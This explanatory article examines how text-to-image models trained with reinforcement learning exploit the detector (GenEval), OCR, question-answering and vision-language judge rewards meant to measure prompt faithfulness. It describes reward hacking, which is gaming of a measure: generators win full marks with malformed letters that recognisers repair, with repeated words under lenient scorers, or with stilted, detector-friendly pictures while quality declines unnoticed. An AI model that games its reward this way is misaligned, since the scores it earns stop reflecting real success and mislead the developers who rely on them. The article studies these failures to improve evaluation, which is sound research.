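# How image generators exploit detector, text-recognition, question-answering and vision-language judge rewards for following the prompt

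## What does it mean to reward an image generator for following its prompt?

A text-to-image model produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Around 2023, researchers began adding a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's pictures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on one family of these methods alone, across pictures, video, speech and 3D shapes.

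Every picture in the second stage needs a score. Some scores estimate how good a picture looks, while a faithfulness reward estimates how well it matches its prompt. If the prompt asks for four brown monkeys, for example, the reward should reflect whether there are four monkeys and whether they are brown. People could judge this easily, but far too slowly. An early setup in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) went through 50,000 pictures in about four hours. Other software therefore does the grading, and it makes mistakes and leaves things out.

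### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow matching models. Both start from a grid of random noise and clean it up in steps until a picture remains. In the flow version, training takes a real picture $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$ and blends them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$, which leads from the picture towards the noise. To make a new picture, the program begins with fresh noise at *t* = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that many researchers in this area start from, takes 40 steps by default.

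The prompt enters this procedure as a list of numbers that influences each step. No part of the procedure counts objects, assigns colours to them or spells, and the generator follows some instructions better than others.

Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, gave five open models the same starting noise with different number words. For requests of two to eight objects, the larger request produced more objects in 80–99% of the pairs whose counts differed. For requests of twelve to thirty, the models drew the exact number in 0–21% of pictures. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the starting noise determines the layout, rather than the number in the prompt, which partly explains these errors. Yue and Vance refine this finding for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Above about ten objects, changing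 the number word, such as swapping "twelve" for "twenty-five", left the composition largely the same and changed the count about as much as new noise would, in no consistent direction.

Crowding may also play a part. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) model a picture as *M* places where an object can sit, and assume that two objects merge if they land in the same place. If *n* objects land at random, the expected number lost is roughly *n*(*n* − 1)/2*M*. With 100 places, a picture loses about 0.4 objects on average when ten are requested and about 1.8 when twenty are, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss. The model cannot explain pictures with too many objects, and Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that merging is the only cause. All nine systems they tested, five of them commercial, did worse as the requested number rose, though some of the commercial pictures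 date from early 2025.

Image generators make more colour errors when a prompt asks for several colours. *Color Bind* (Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave a lone object the requested colour 61% of the time, but only 26% when the prompt named two objects in very different colours. The newer FLUX model's accuracy fell less, from 56% to 49%. When the researchers accepted either of the two colours on either object, Stable Diffusion's 26% rose to 50%, so a good part of the error came from colours that had swapped or leaked. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces such leaks to particular features inside a model. Amplifying the features for "red" turned a blue object red in 25% of pictures, and more often turned the surroundings red.

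Image generators misspell words because the text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers, usually receives common words as single units rather than as letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) found that one encoder then in wide use retained enough information to spell only 66% of the most common English words, compared with 98% for a similar encoder that reads individual bytes. The best generators have since improved a great deal. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026), the strongest models render text cleanly, while others make more errors as the text gets longer. Text is also hard to render because one wrong letter spoils the result (*Visual Generation in the New Era*, 2026).

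### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, something that produces pictures and changes in response to their scores. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), borrowed from language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow models.

The program takes a single prompt and generates a group of pictures for it, 24 in the Flow-GRPO experiments. A flow model normally follows a fixed path once it has its starting noise, so Liu and colleagues add a little randomness at every step to let the policy try alternatives. A check then gives each finished picture a score *R*, and the program converts the scores into advantages:

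$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

A picture that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage. The update makes the steps that led to such pictures more probable and the steps that led to below-average pictures less probable. The program then repeats the process with other prompts.

If one picture in a group of four passes the check and scores 1, while the other three score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing picture therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each failure has −0.58. A group that scores 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 has exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A difference of 0.01, quite possibly an accident of the scoring software, pushes the policy as hard as the difference between passing and failing the check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*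 (2026) lists this magnifying effect among the causes of trouble in image training.

A model learns nothing from a group of pictures that all score the same. Black and colleagues ran into this with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", which their model never drew successfully before training. Training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, but the model got better at it because what it learned from other prompts carried over.

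Two further terms recur in this work. A KL penalty subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from the original model's (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that the original model is rarely the best one available, so keeping the policy near it slows learning and discourages pictures that the original would hardly ever have drawn. Best-of-*N* selection involves no training. The program samples *N* pictures for a prompt and keeps the one with the top score.

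### Four automatic checks

- A detector reward comes from an object detector, software that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture, and depends on whether the objects, boxes and colours it reports fit the prompt; the best-known version is GenEval, a benchmark that also serves as a reward.
- An OCR reward comes from optical character recognition, which reads the lettering in the picture so that a program can compare it with the requested text.
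- A question-answering score comes from a model's answers to questions that another program has derived from the prompt, such as "Are the monkeys brown?"
- A VLM judge is a vision-language model, one that takes pictures and text as input and produces text, with instructions to describe, rate, compare or criticise the generated pictures.

Question-answering and vision-language judge rewards overlap in practice. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model answer a yes/no checklist for each prompt and use the fraction of "yes" answers as the reward.

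Much of the appeal of all four checks comes from mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has worked very well for language models on problems with answers a program can verify. The program checks that the final number equals the known solution or that the code passes its tests. Prompts for "four monkeys" or a sign that says "STOP" look like the same sort of problem. Liu and colleagues classify GenEval and the OCR task as "verifiable rewards", and their training raised scores from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on the OCR task.

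*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view and describes rewards for pictures as often non-verifiable, imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. The two descriptions fit different parts of the process. A program can compare a 4 in the prompt with a 4 in the detector's output without error. But the detector is a neural network that has to get its 4 from the pixels, and it can make mistakes that are not possible when checking a sum. Getting the number right also satisfies less of the request than it does in mathematics, because someone who asks for a picture of four monkeys wants much more than the right count, while someone who asks for the solution to an equation mostly wants the right number.

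### Two ways for a score to mislead

Reward hacking, or exploitation, means raising the training score without making the improvement it was meant to measure, or while worsening something it leaves out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then outscores one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom would have avoided the problem. Roughly, a reward can safely omit things if they matter less, combined, than any one thing it includes. A check that only counts monkeys fails that test because it omits nearly everything else about the picture.

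One way the reward can fail is a false pass, in which the check accepts a picture that a person would say does not match the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the generator draws three brown monkeys beside a brown sack. The detector labels the sack a monkey, counts four and gives the picture full marks.

Suppose instead that the policy draws exactly four brown monkeys, and the detector correctly counts four. Before training, the monkeys sat in a sunlit forest. Now they stand in a row against a blank wall, their fur looks like moulded plastic, and every new sample shows the same row. This is an unmeasured loss, meaning a fall in realism, quality or variety that the check does not detect even though its result is correct.

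A better detector would catch the sack but wouldn't fix the plastic fur. Black and colleagues supply an extreme case of the second failure, from a reward that had nothing to do with prompts. They scored pictures by how large their files remained after compression. The model ended up producing noise with no recognisable content, even though the file sizes were measured correctly every time. The two failures can be hard to tell apart, mainly when a picture contains artifacts, which are visible defects such as fused limbs or duplicated outlines. If two monkeys share a torso, one person may count four monkeys and complain about the drawing, while another may refuse to count four.

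Authors differ on how much of this to call hacking. Hong and colleagues use the term when a policy scores well but does badly on the true goal. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues use it when reward rises while image quality or diversity declines. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly looks for scores that rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter condition, which He and colleagues adopt. Under this condition, hacking occurs only if the trained policy does worse on the true goal than the model it started from.

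The same experiment can count as reward hacking under one definition and not under another. Suppose training lifts a detector's pass rate from 60% to 95%, but people find that the true rate has risen from 60% to only 75% and that the pictures look somewhat flatter. This is reward hacking if the term means a gap between measured and true accuracy, or a loss of quality. If it means that the policy is worse overall than the original, the answer depends on how much flatness one would accept for 15 points of accuracy, which nobody has specified. Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking" in their main runs, but by this they mean little loss of quality or diversity, so the result leaves open how many of the passes were false.

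### Measuring what the reward leaves out

To find losses that the training reward doesn't measure, researchers score the trained policy's pictures with something else. A scorer not used in training is called a held-out judge. Five measures are common.

| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| DeQA | A multimodal language model that grades how far distortion, damaged texture and similar low-level flaws hurt a picture |
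| Aesthetic score | A simple model that predicts how attractive people would find a picture, based on 176,000 human ratings |
| ImageReward | A model of human preference that covers match to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness |
| PickScore | A model of human preference that learned from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt |
| Human comparison | People look at two pictures for one prompt and choose the better, ideally without knowing which system made which |

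All but the last of these measures are also models, and they have their own weaknesses. When Hong and colleagues paired clean pictures with visibly defective ones, the aesthetic score rated the clean picture higher 42% of the time, DeQA 51% and ImageReward 68%, where chance would give 50%. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator directly on PickScore, the score kept rising while the actual quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. A steady score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that nothing has been lost, and even weaker if the measure was also used as the reward.

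Human comparison is the best of the five for overall quality, but it is an imperfect test of faithfulness to the prompt. Using about five million such votes, Ban and colleagues found that votes carry little information about whether every requested object is present. Even careful counts can differ. In Yue and Vance's study, two people who separately counted the same generated picture agreed at the first attempt only 50–82% of the time.

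## How does an object detector score a picture, and is a higher score a real gain?

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) designed the *GENEVAL* benchmark to test finished image generators and to explain each failure, for example by reporting how many giraffes the detector found. Researchers now also train generators on the benchmark, so its rules shape what generators learn to draw.

### How GenEval reaches a verdict

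A script writes the prompts by filling the blanks in templates such as "a photo of [number] [object]s" with random picks from 80 kinds of everyday object, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and the positions above, below, left of and right of. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six groups.

| Group | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a bench | 80 |
| Two objects | a photo of a book and a laptop | 99 |
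| Counting | a photo of four giraffes | 80 |
| Colours | a photo of a red bicycle | 94 |
| Position | a photo of a bench left of a bear | 100 |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign | 100 |

For each prompt, the script also saves the requirements in machine-readable form, such as one bicycle, colour red. The scoring program compares the picture with this record, so it doesn't have to interpret the prompt.

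An object detector then examines the picture. GenEval uses Mask2Former, which was trained on COCO, a large set of photographs labelled with the same 80 kinds of object. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a label, a box around the object, a mask marking its pixels, and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally ignores detections with a confidence below 0.3. That threshold worked badly for counting because the detector tended to add extra low-confidence boxes when a picture contained several objects of one kind. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised it to 0.9 for the counting group. Agreement with human annotators rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

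The program next checks that the requested objects are in the picture. In the counting group, the number of boxes must equal the requested number. In the other five groups, extra objects are allowed, so a picture with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

Colour needs a second model, because the detector doesn't report it. The program cuts out the object's box, paints everything outside the mask grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. CLIP compares the cut-out with a caption for each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", and the program takes the best match as the object's colour. It always assigns a single colour, even if the bicycle is half red and half blue. On prompts that name two coloured objects, cutting and greying raised agreement with human annotators from a kappa of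 0.01 with the whole picture to 0.49, while pairs of annotators reached 0.65.

Position depends only on the boxes. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the horizontal centres of two boxes and $w_A$ and $w_B$ their widths, object B is to the right of object A when

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

For a bench 300 pixels wide and a bear 200 pixels wide, the centres must be more than 50 pixels apart. The margin is there because people don't think of two nearly merged objects as being to the left and right of each other. The same rule applies to above and below, with heights in place of widths.

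A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The program averages the results within each group and then averages the six group scores. Nearly every recent generator can draw a single object, so the single-object group adds about 0.16 to its total.

Ghosh and colleagues tested these verdicts against 6,000 annotations of 1,200 pictures, 400 from each of two generators and 400 from a web search for real images. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's verdicts matched theirs 91% of the time.

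The average scores suggest that GenEval rejects correct pictures more often than it passes incorrect ones, which the agreement rate alone can't show. Across the three sources, the average score was 0.57 from people and 0.49 from GenEval. If these averages hold for the pictures in the agreement study, the 17 points of disagreement would consist of roughly 13 points of correct pictures that GenEval rejected and 4 points of incorrect pictures that it passed. This rough estimate covers only pictures from generators that had never trained against the detector.

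### Partial credit for near misses

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a policy learns nothing from a group in which every picture has three or five giraffes instead of four. Liu and colleagues therefore used a graded version of GenEval to train Flow-GRPO. For counting prompts the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. For "a photo of four giraffes", the two versions give these scores:

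| Giraffes detected | Strict score | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a group of four pictures shows three, four, five and eight giraffes. The graded rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.375, which gives advantages of +0.33, +1.00, +0.33 and −1.67. The update makes the three-giraffe picture slightly more likely, even though its count is wrong, because its reward is above the group's average. Later, when most pictures in a group have four giraffes, the same picture falls below the average and the update makes it less likely.

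When a prompt asks for four giraffes, the formula gives a picture of eight the same score as an empty field. Being off by one lowers the score by 0.5 when the prompt asks for two objects, but by only 0.25 when it asks for four. As printed, the formula also goes negative when the count is more than double the number requested, so nine giraffes would score −0.25.

For position and colour prompts, a picture earns part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the position or colour is right too. A picture with a bench and a bear in the wrong positions therefore still scores higher than one that leaves out the bear.

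The same model can have two different GenEval scores, depending on whether near misses earn partial credit. *Self-OPD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Flow-GRPO starts from. Before Flow-GRPO training, it scored 0.52 under strict scoring and 0.62 with partial credit. After training, it scored 0.90 and 0.95. The well-known Flow-GRPO result, a rise from 0.63 to 0.95, is much closer to the partial-credit scores. Strict scoring gives lower scores before and after training but a slightly larger gain, 38 points instead of 33.

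Partial-credit scoring can give a lower GenEval score than strict scoring. Zhang and colleagues reported a strict score of 0.46 and a partial-credit score of 0.40 for one model trained on PickScore with a related method. This would be impossible if partial credit only added points for near misses. The partial-credit version probably also penalises extra objects, which strict GenEval tolerates outside the counting group. Anyone comparing GenEval scores from different papers needs to know which version each paper used.

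### What the rules leave out

For the giraffe prompt, GenEval uses only the detector's labels and confidences. A giraffe with five legs passes if the detector labels it a giraffe with enough confidence, and four identical copies of one giraffe count the same as four different giraffes. Background, lighting, texture and style have no direct effect on the score.

The program also doesn't check that two boxes cover two different animals. If the detector draws two high-confidence boxes on a malformed giraffe with two heads, the program counts two giraffes, and the picture may pass when it should fail. Ghosh and colleagues note a similar limit, that GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands.

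Ghosh and colleagues asked their annotators to rate how realistic the objects looked, from 1 to 3, but did not include the ratings in the GenEval score. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to isolate particular errors, since realism can be measured separately. In training, though, the policy can make less realistic pictures without losing reward. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows examples of visibly distorted pictures that people rated poorly and GenEval scored highly. Those pictures came from ordinary generators, so they show that GenEval's scores can differ from people's ratings, but not how often training exploits the difference.

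According to Ghosh and colleagues, the detector sometimes merges overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, and it handles clip art less well than photographs. A policy could therefore raise its score by spacing the giraffes further apart and drawing them more like photographs, even if it was already drawing the right number.

The position rule has a similar bias. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a suitcase under a table overlaps heavily with the table's bounding box, so GenEval would probably reject a correct picture. The reward then favours a less natural picture with the suitcase well below the table, and the policy would learn that placement instead of the ordinary meaning of "under".

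### What training on the reward achieved

Training on the graded reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score in every group. Liu and colleagues trained the model most on the groups where it started out weakest.

| Group | Before | After | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 41% |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 18% |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 6% |
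| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 6% |
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger commercial model, scored 0.84 in the same comparison. Flow-GRPO's strict score of 0.90 would still be higher.

Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that also appeared in the test set, including those that named the same two objects in a different order, so the model can't have memorised the test. However, the training and test prompts share templates and vocabulary, and the same detector scores the images for both. A policy that had learned to satisfy this detector would score as well on the test as one that had learned to count.

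The score also doesn't measure what the policy lost. Runs with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.95, but the pictures were much worse without the penalty, as a later section describes.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Liu and colleagues ran three transfer tests. In the first, they trained a model on prompts that used 60 of the 80 kinds of object and tested it on the other 20. Its overall score on those 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90, while its counting score rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and its position score from 0.26 to 0.84. The model had evidently learned something about number and arrangement that doesn't depend on the particular object.

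In the second test, the model trained on prompts for two, three or four objects and then had to draw five or six. Its score rose from 0.13 to 0.48. This is a big improvement, but the model still failed about half the time, compared with about one time in twenty on the numbers it had practised. What it learned about number applies only partly to larger numbers.

Both of these tests reuse GenEval's detector, Mask2Former. They show that the policy learned more than a list of objects and numbers, but it may still have learned a way of drawing that suits the detector. Such a habit could carry over to new objects and larger groups as easily as a real skill.

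The third test, T2I-CompBench++, is more informative on this point because it uses different graders. Its prompts are more varied than GenEval's and include substantially different objects and relationships. Marjit and colleagues describe how it scores most of its categories: the detector UniDet scores spatial relationships, and the question-answering model BLIP-VQA scores colour, shape and texture.

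| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | Detector (UniDet) |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | Detector (UniDet) |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | Question answering (BLIP-VQA) |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | Question answering (BLIP-VQA) |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | Question answering (BLIP-VQA) |

UniDet's score for 2D position nearly doubled. Such a large gain would be unlikely if the policy had only exploited quirks in Mask2Former, unless UniDet shares them. The two detectors may share some, because any detector probably recognises well-separated, conventional-looking objects more easily. But that alone seems unlikely to explain the result. A detector may fail to recognise a bear, but if it recognises both the bear and the bench, the order of their boxes usually matches the order in the picture.

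The evidence from outside object detection is thinner. Scores from the question-answering model rose four to five points for colour and shape and fell one point for texture. These small changes are unsurprising, since GenEval never tests shape or texture and the generator was already fairly good at colour. The score for number also rose, from 0.593 to 0.675, while the score for non-spatial relationships barely changed, from 0.315 to 0.320. The categories closest to the training reward improved most, as one would expect if the generator had learned specific skills rather than a general ability to follow prompts.

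All three transfer tests measure faithfulness, so none of them could detect an unmeasured loss.

### Detectors have fallen behind the generators

When Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval against human judgments in 2023, image generators were much weaker than today's. Kamath and colleagues later repeated the check with eight generators, some released before the first check and some in the years after it. They collected 23,226 annotations, three for each picture, and took the majority answer. To stop people from marking a picture down for poor drawing, they asked separately whether it matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed. All three annotators agreed on 85% of the pictures.

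| Generator | GenEval's score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scored the oldest model slightly too high and every other model too low, by as much as 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. It is large enough to change the rankings. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers introducing new generators often claim improvements of two or three points on this benchmark, which is far less than the error.

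Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to the age of the models inside GenEval. Mask2Former was trained on COCO photographs, and pictures from newer generators look less and less like them. In one example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush in the requested position, but the detector labelled it a bird. The toothbrush was apparently in the sky, where birds often appear in COCO, while COCO's toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms and people's hands. A generator may therefore lose points for correctly following an unusual request.

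A more recent check supports this. *EPIC* (2026) describes a method for steering a generator while it draws. GenEval rejected 227 of the method's pictures, but an appendix reports that the vision-language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The disagreements covered counting, position and colour. The check is limited because the auditor was another model, and because it examined only rejected pictures and so could not have found any pictures that GenEval wrongly accepted.

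Each gap in the table is the share of pictures the detector wrongly rejected minus the share it wrongly passed, so the gap alone doesn't show how large either share is. For Gemini, the gap is 17.7 points and people rejected only 6.9% of the pictures, so false passes can't exceed 6.9% and wrongful rejections must lie between 17.7% and 24.6%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two scores match closely, but there could still be many errors of both kinds that cancel out.

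Wrongful rejections can harm training when GenEval is the reward. Suppose a strong policy generates 24 correct pictures for one prompt and the detector wrongly rejects four of them. Under pass-or-fail scoring, each rejected picture has an advantage of −2.24 and each accepted one +0.45, so the update pushes the policy away from each rejected picture about five times as hard as it pushes towards each accepted one. Random errors would mostly slow learning, but errors like the toothbrush and the suitcase are systematic, and a policy could learn from them to avoid unusual settings and overlapping objects.

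### How much of the gain is real?

The drift also means that a policy can gain points without becoming more faithful to the prompt. If the detector initially rejects some correct pictures, the policy can raise its score by redrawing them in a way that the detector recognises. Kamath and colleagues found that the human score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was about 7 points above its GenEval score. The Flow-GRPO experiments used the smaller Medium model. If its gap is similar, easier recognition might account for about 7 points of the 38-point rise in the strict score, or somewhat more if false passes offset some of the false rejections.

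That leaves around 30 points, which must come from pictures that match their prompts better or from new false passes. The transfer results favour the first explanation, especially for position, where a second detector showed a large gain on different prompts. The evidence is weaker for counting, because the five-and-six-object test used the original detector and because fused or duplicated animals could most easily produce a false pass in counting.

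The human studies don't show how many false passes occur after training. Ghosh and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues examined pictures from generators that had not been trained to satisfy the detector, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward whatever the detector accepts. An error that affects 4% of ordinary pictures could become much more common if the policy learned a reliable way to trigger it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking still occurs on certain prompts, even with the KL penalty. Measuring false passes directly would require people to count the objects in the trained policy's pictures and compare their counts with the detector's.

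Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, a harder test, because human judges found that the best generators already got almost all of the original GenEval right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 96.7% when another model first added detail to the prompts. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten separate requirements. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. According to human annotators, Qwen-Image did best, meeting 85.3% of the individual requirements but getting only 35.8% of whole prompts entirely right. That is close to the 38% or so expected if each requirement had an independent 85.3% chance of success.

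In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2 4B, a generator with four billion parameters, on GenEval and three other rewards, then tested it on GenEval and GenEval 2. Its GenEval score rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and its GenEval 2 score, which comes from a question-answering model, rose from 0.22 to 0.28. The second gain is smaller in absolute terms but at least as large in proportion to the starting score. Neither change can be attributed to the GenEval reward alone, because the training also cut the number of drawing steps from 50 to 4.

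FLUX.2 9B, a larger model without this training, scored 0.76 on GenEval and 0.36 on GenEval 2. The trained 4B model scored well above it on GenEval but well below it on GenEval 2. Huang and colleagues' training made the smaller model better at the short requests it had practised, but the model still trailed the larger one when a prompt combined many requirements.

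## How can badly formed lettering earn full marks from a text recogniser?

Text recognisers are built to recover words from bad scans and photographs, so a good one returns the intended word even when some of its letters are broken. This helps with reading a crumpled receipt, but it means a sign with broken letters can match the exact words in the prompt and earn full marks.

### From a sign to a score

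Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that ask for a sign with a particular text. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 of these prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. The reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested and $N_e$ is the edit distance between the requested text and the text the recogniser reads. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other.

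Suppose the sign should say RESTAURANT, which has ten letters. If the policy paints a clean RESTAURENT, the edit distance is 1 and the reward is 0.9. If it spells the word correctly but leaves a stroke out of the N, and the recogniser still returns an N, the edit distance is 0 and the reward is 1.0. In a group with two signs of each kind, the malformed ones have an advantage of +1 and the misspelt ones −1, so the update makes broken letters more likely. Once the recogniser reads every sign in a group correctly, they all score 1.0 and the reward no longer favours well-formed letters.

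Liu and colleagues measure accuracy with the reward formula, so the rise from 59% to 92% is a rise in the average reward and doesn't mean that 92% of the signs were right. With ten-letter signs, 92% could mean that four in five are perfect and the rest have four wrong letters each, or that one in five is perfect and the rest have one wrong letter each. The 92% also includes any letters that the recogniser wrongly accepted.

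### Repaired letters and skipped letters

*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways recognisers mishandle generated lettering. A recogniser may fill in a broken letter based on which letters usually go together. It may also treat a region too blurred to read with confidence as if it contained no text.

Vision-language models do something similar with damaged documents. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or covered characters on identity cards, receipts and invoices, then tested whether models read what was still legible and left blanks for the rest. GPT-4o scored 36 out of 100 on the unclear characters, and no model without special training scored higher. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to training data in which the text is nearly always legible.

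The image generator gets credit for a malformed letter whenever the recogniser reads it as the letter requested. If three of the ten letters in RESTAURANT are malformed and the recogniser reads all three as the correct letters, the sign scores 1.0. A stricter reader that counted only well-formed letters would score it 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues write that skipping also lowers the edit distance, but this is only sometimes true. Suppose a blurred patch covers the place where *m* requested letters belong, and the recogniser would read *k* wrong letters there if it didn't skip the patch. Reading the patch adds the larger of *m* and *k* to the edit distance, and skipping it adds *m*. Skipping therefore lowers the distance only if *k* is greater than *m*.

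If the policy blurs the last four letters of RESTAURANT, the sign scores 0.6 whether the recogniser skips them or reads four wrong ones. If it smears eight letters into that space, the sign scores 0.2 when the recogniser reads them and 0.6 when it skips them. The policy gains most from blurring lettering that nobody requested, where *m* is zero. A stray six-letter word under a perfect sign cuts the reward to 0.4 if it is legible, but if it is too blurred to read, the reward is the same as if the word were left out.

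### Extra and repeated text

Some of the code in use is more lenient than the formula. The scorer in VeRL-Omni, a library for training image generators, removes spaces, ignores capitalisation, and sets the edit distance to 0 if the requested text appears anywhere in the recognised text (*Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr*). VeRL-Omni's *Quickstart* applies this scorer to the OCR prompts from Flow-GRPO. Another project, Pref-Restoration, has the same rule in a folder named after Flow-GRPO. Its version also accepts any reading with a confidence above zero, so a low-confidence reading counts as much as a high-confidence one.

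Under this rule, a sign with RESTAURANT written twice scores 1.0, as does one with RESTAURANTS. The published formula gives the repeated word 0. The rule probably exists to forgive harmless extras such as a street number, but it also lets a policy improve its chance of full marks by repeating the word. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of reading correctly, three attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one success. We can't tell from the code how often policies learn to do this. Zhu and colleagues mention extraneous and repeated words as typical faults of generated text, and they designed their reward to penalise them.

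### Do models notice malformed characters?

Zhu and colleagues used eight generators to produce text-heavy pictures. An OCR system drafted a transcription of each picture, and annotators corrected it, replacing every malformed character with a special marker. A character counted as malformed if blur, warping, missing strokes or extra marks made it harder to recognise. If letters had fused so badly that nobody could count them, the annotators replaced the whole word with a single placeholder.

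Chinese has over 8,000 characters, far too many to cover every possible broken form by hand, so the researchers also made artificial errors by deleting, swapping and inserting strokes. The collection has 1.4 million samples, about half of them annotated by hand, and the separate test set has 1,061.

In the test, a model had to transcribe the text in each picture and mark the malformed characters. It received credit if its number of markers was close enough to the annotators' number. If the annotators marked ten, anything from 7 to 14 passed, so a model could earn credit for marking the wrong characters. The scores below are F1 scores for whole pictures, which combine the share of a model's reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

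| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three OCR systems | 0.000 | 0.008–0.025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| TextPecker (two versions) | 0.862–0.870 | 0.925–0.927 |

The zeros for the OCR systems were almost inevitable, because an ordinary recogniser has no symbol for "malformed". The zeros still matter for training, since a reward program receives only the recogniser's output. The general vision-language models had instructions to use the marker but rarely used it correctly.

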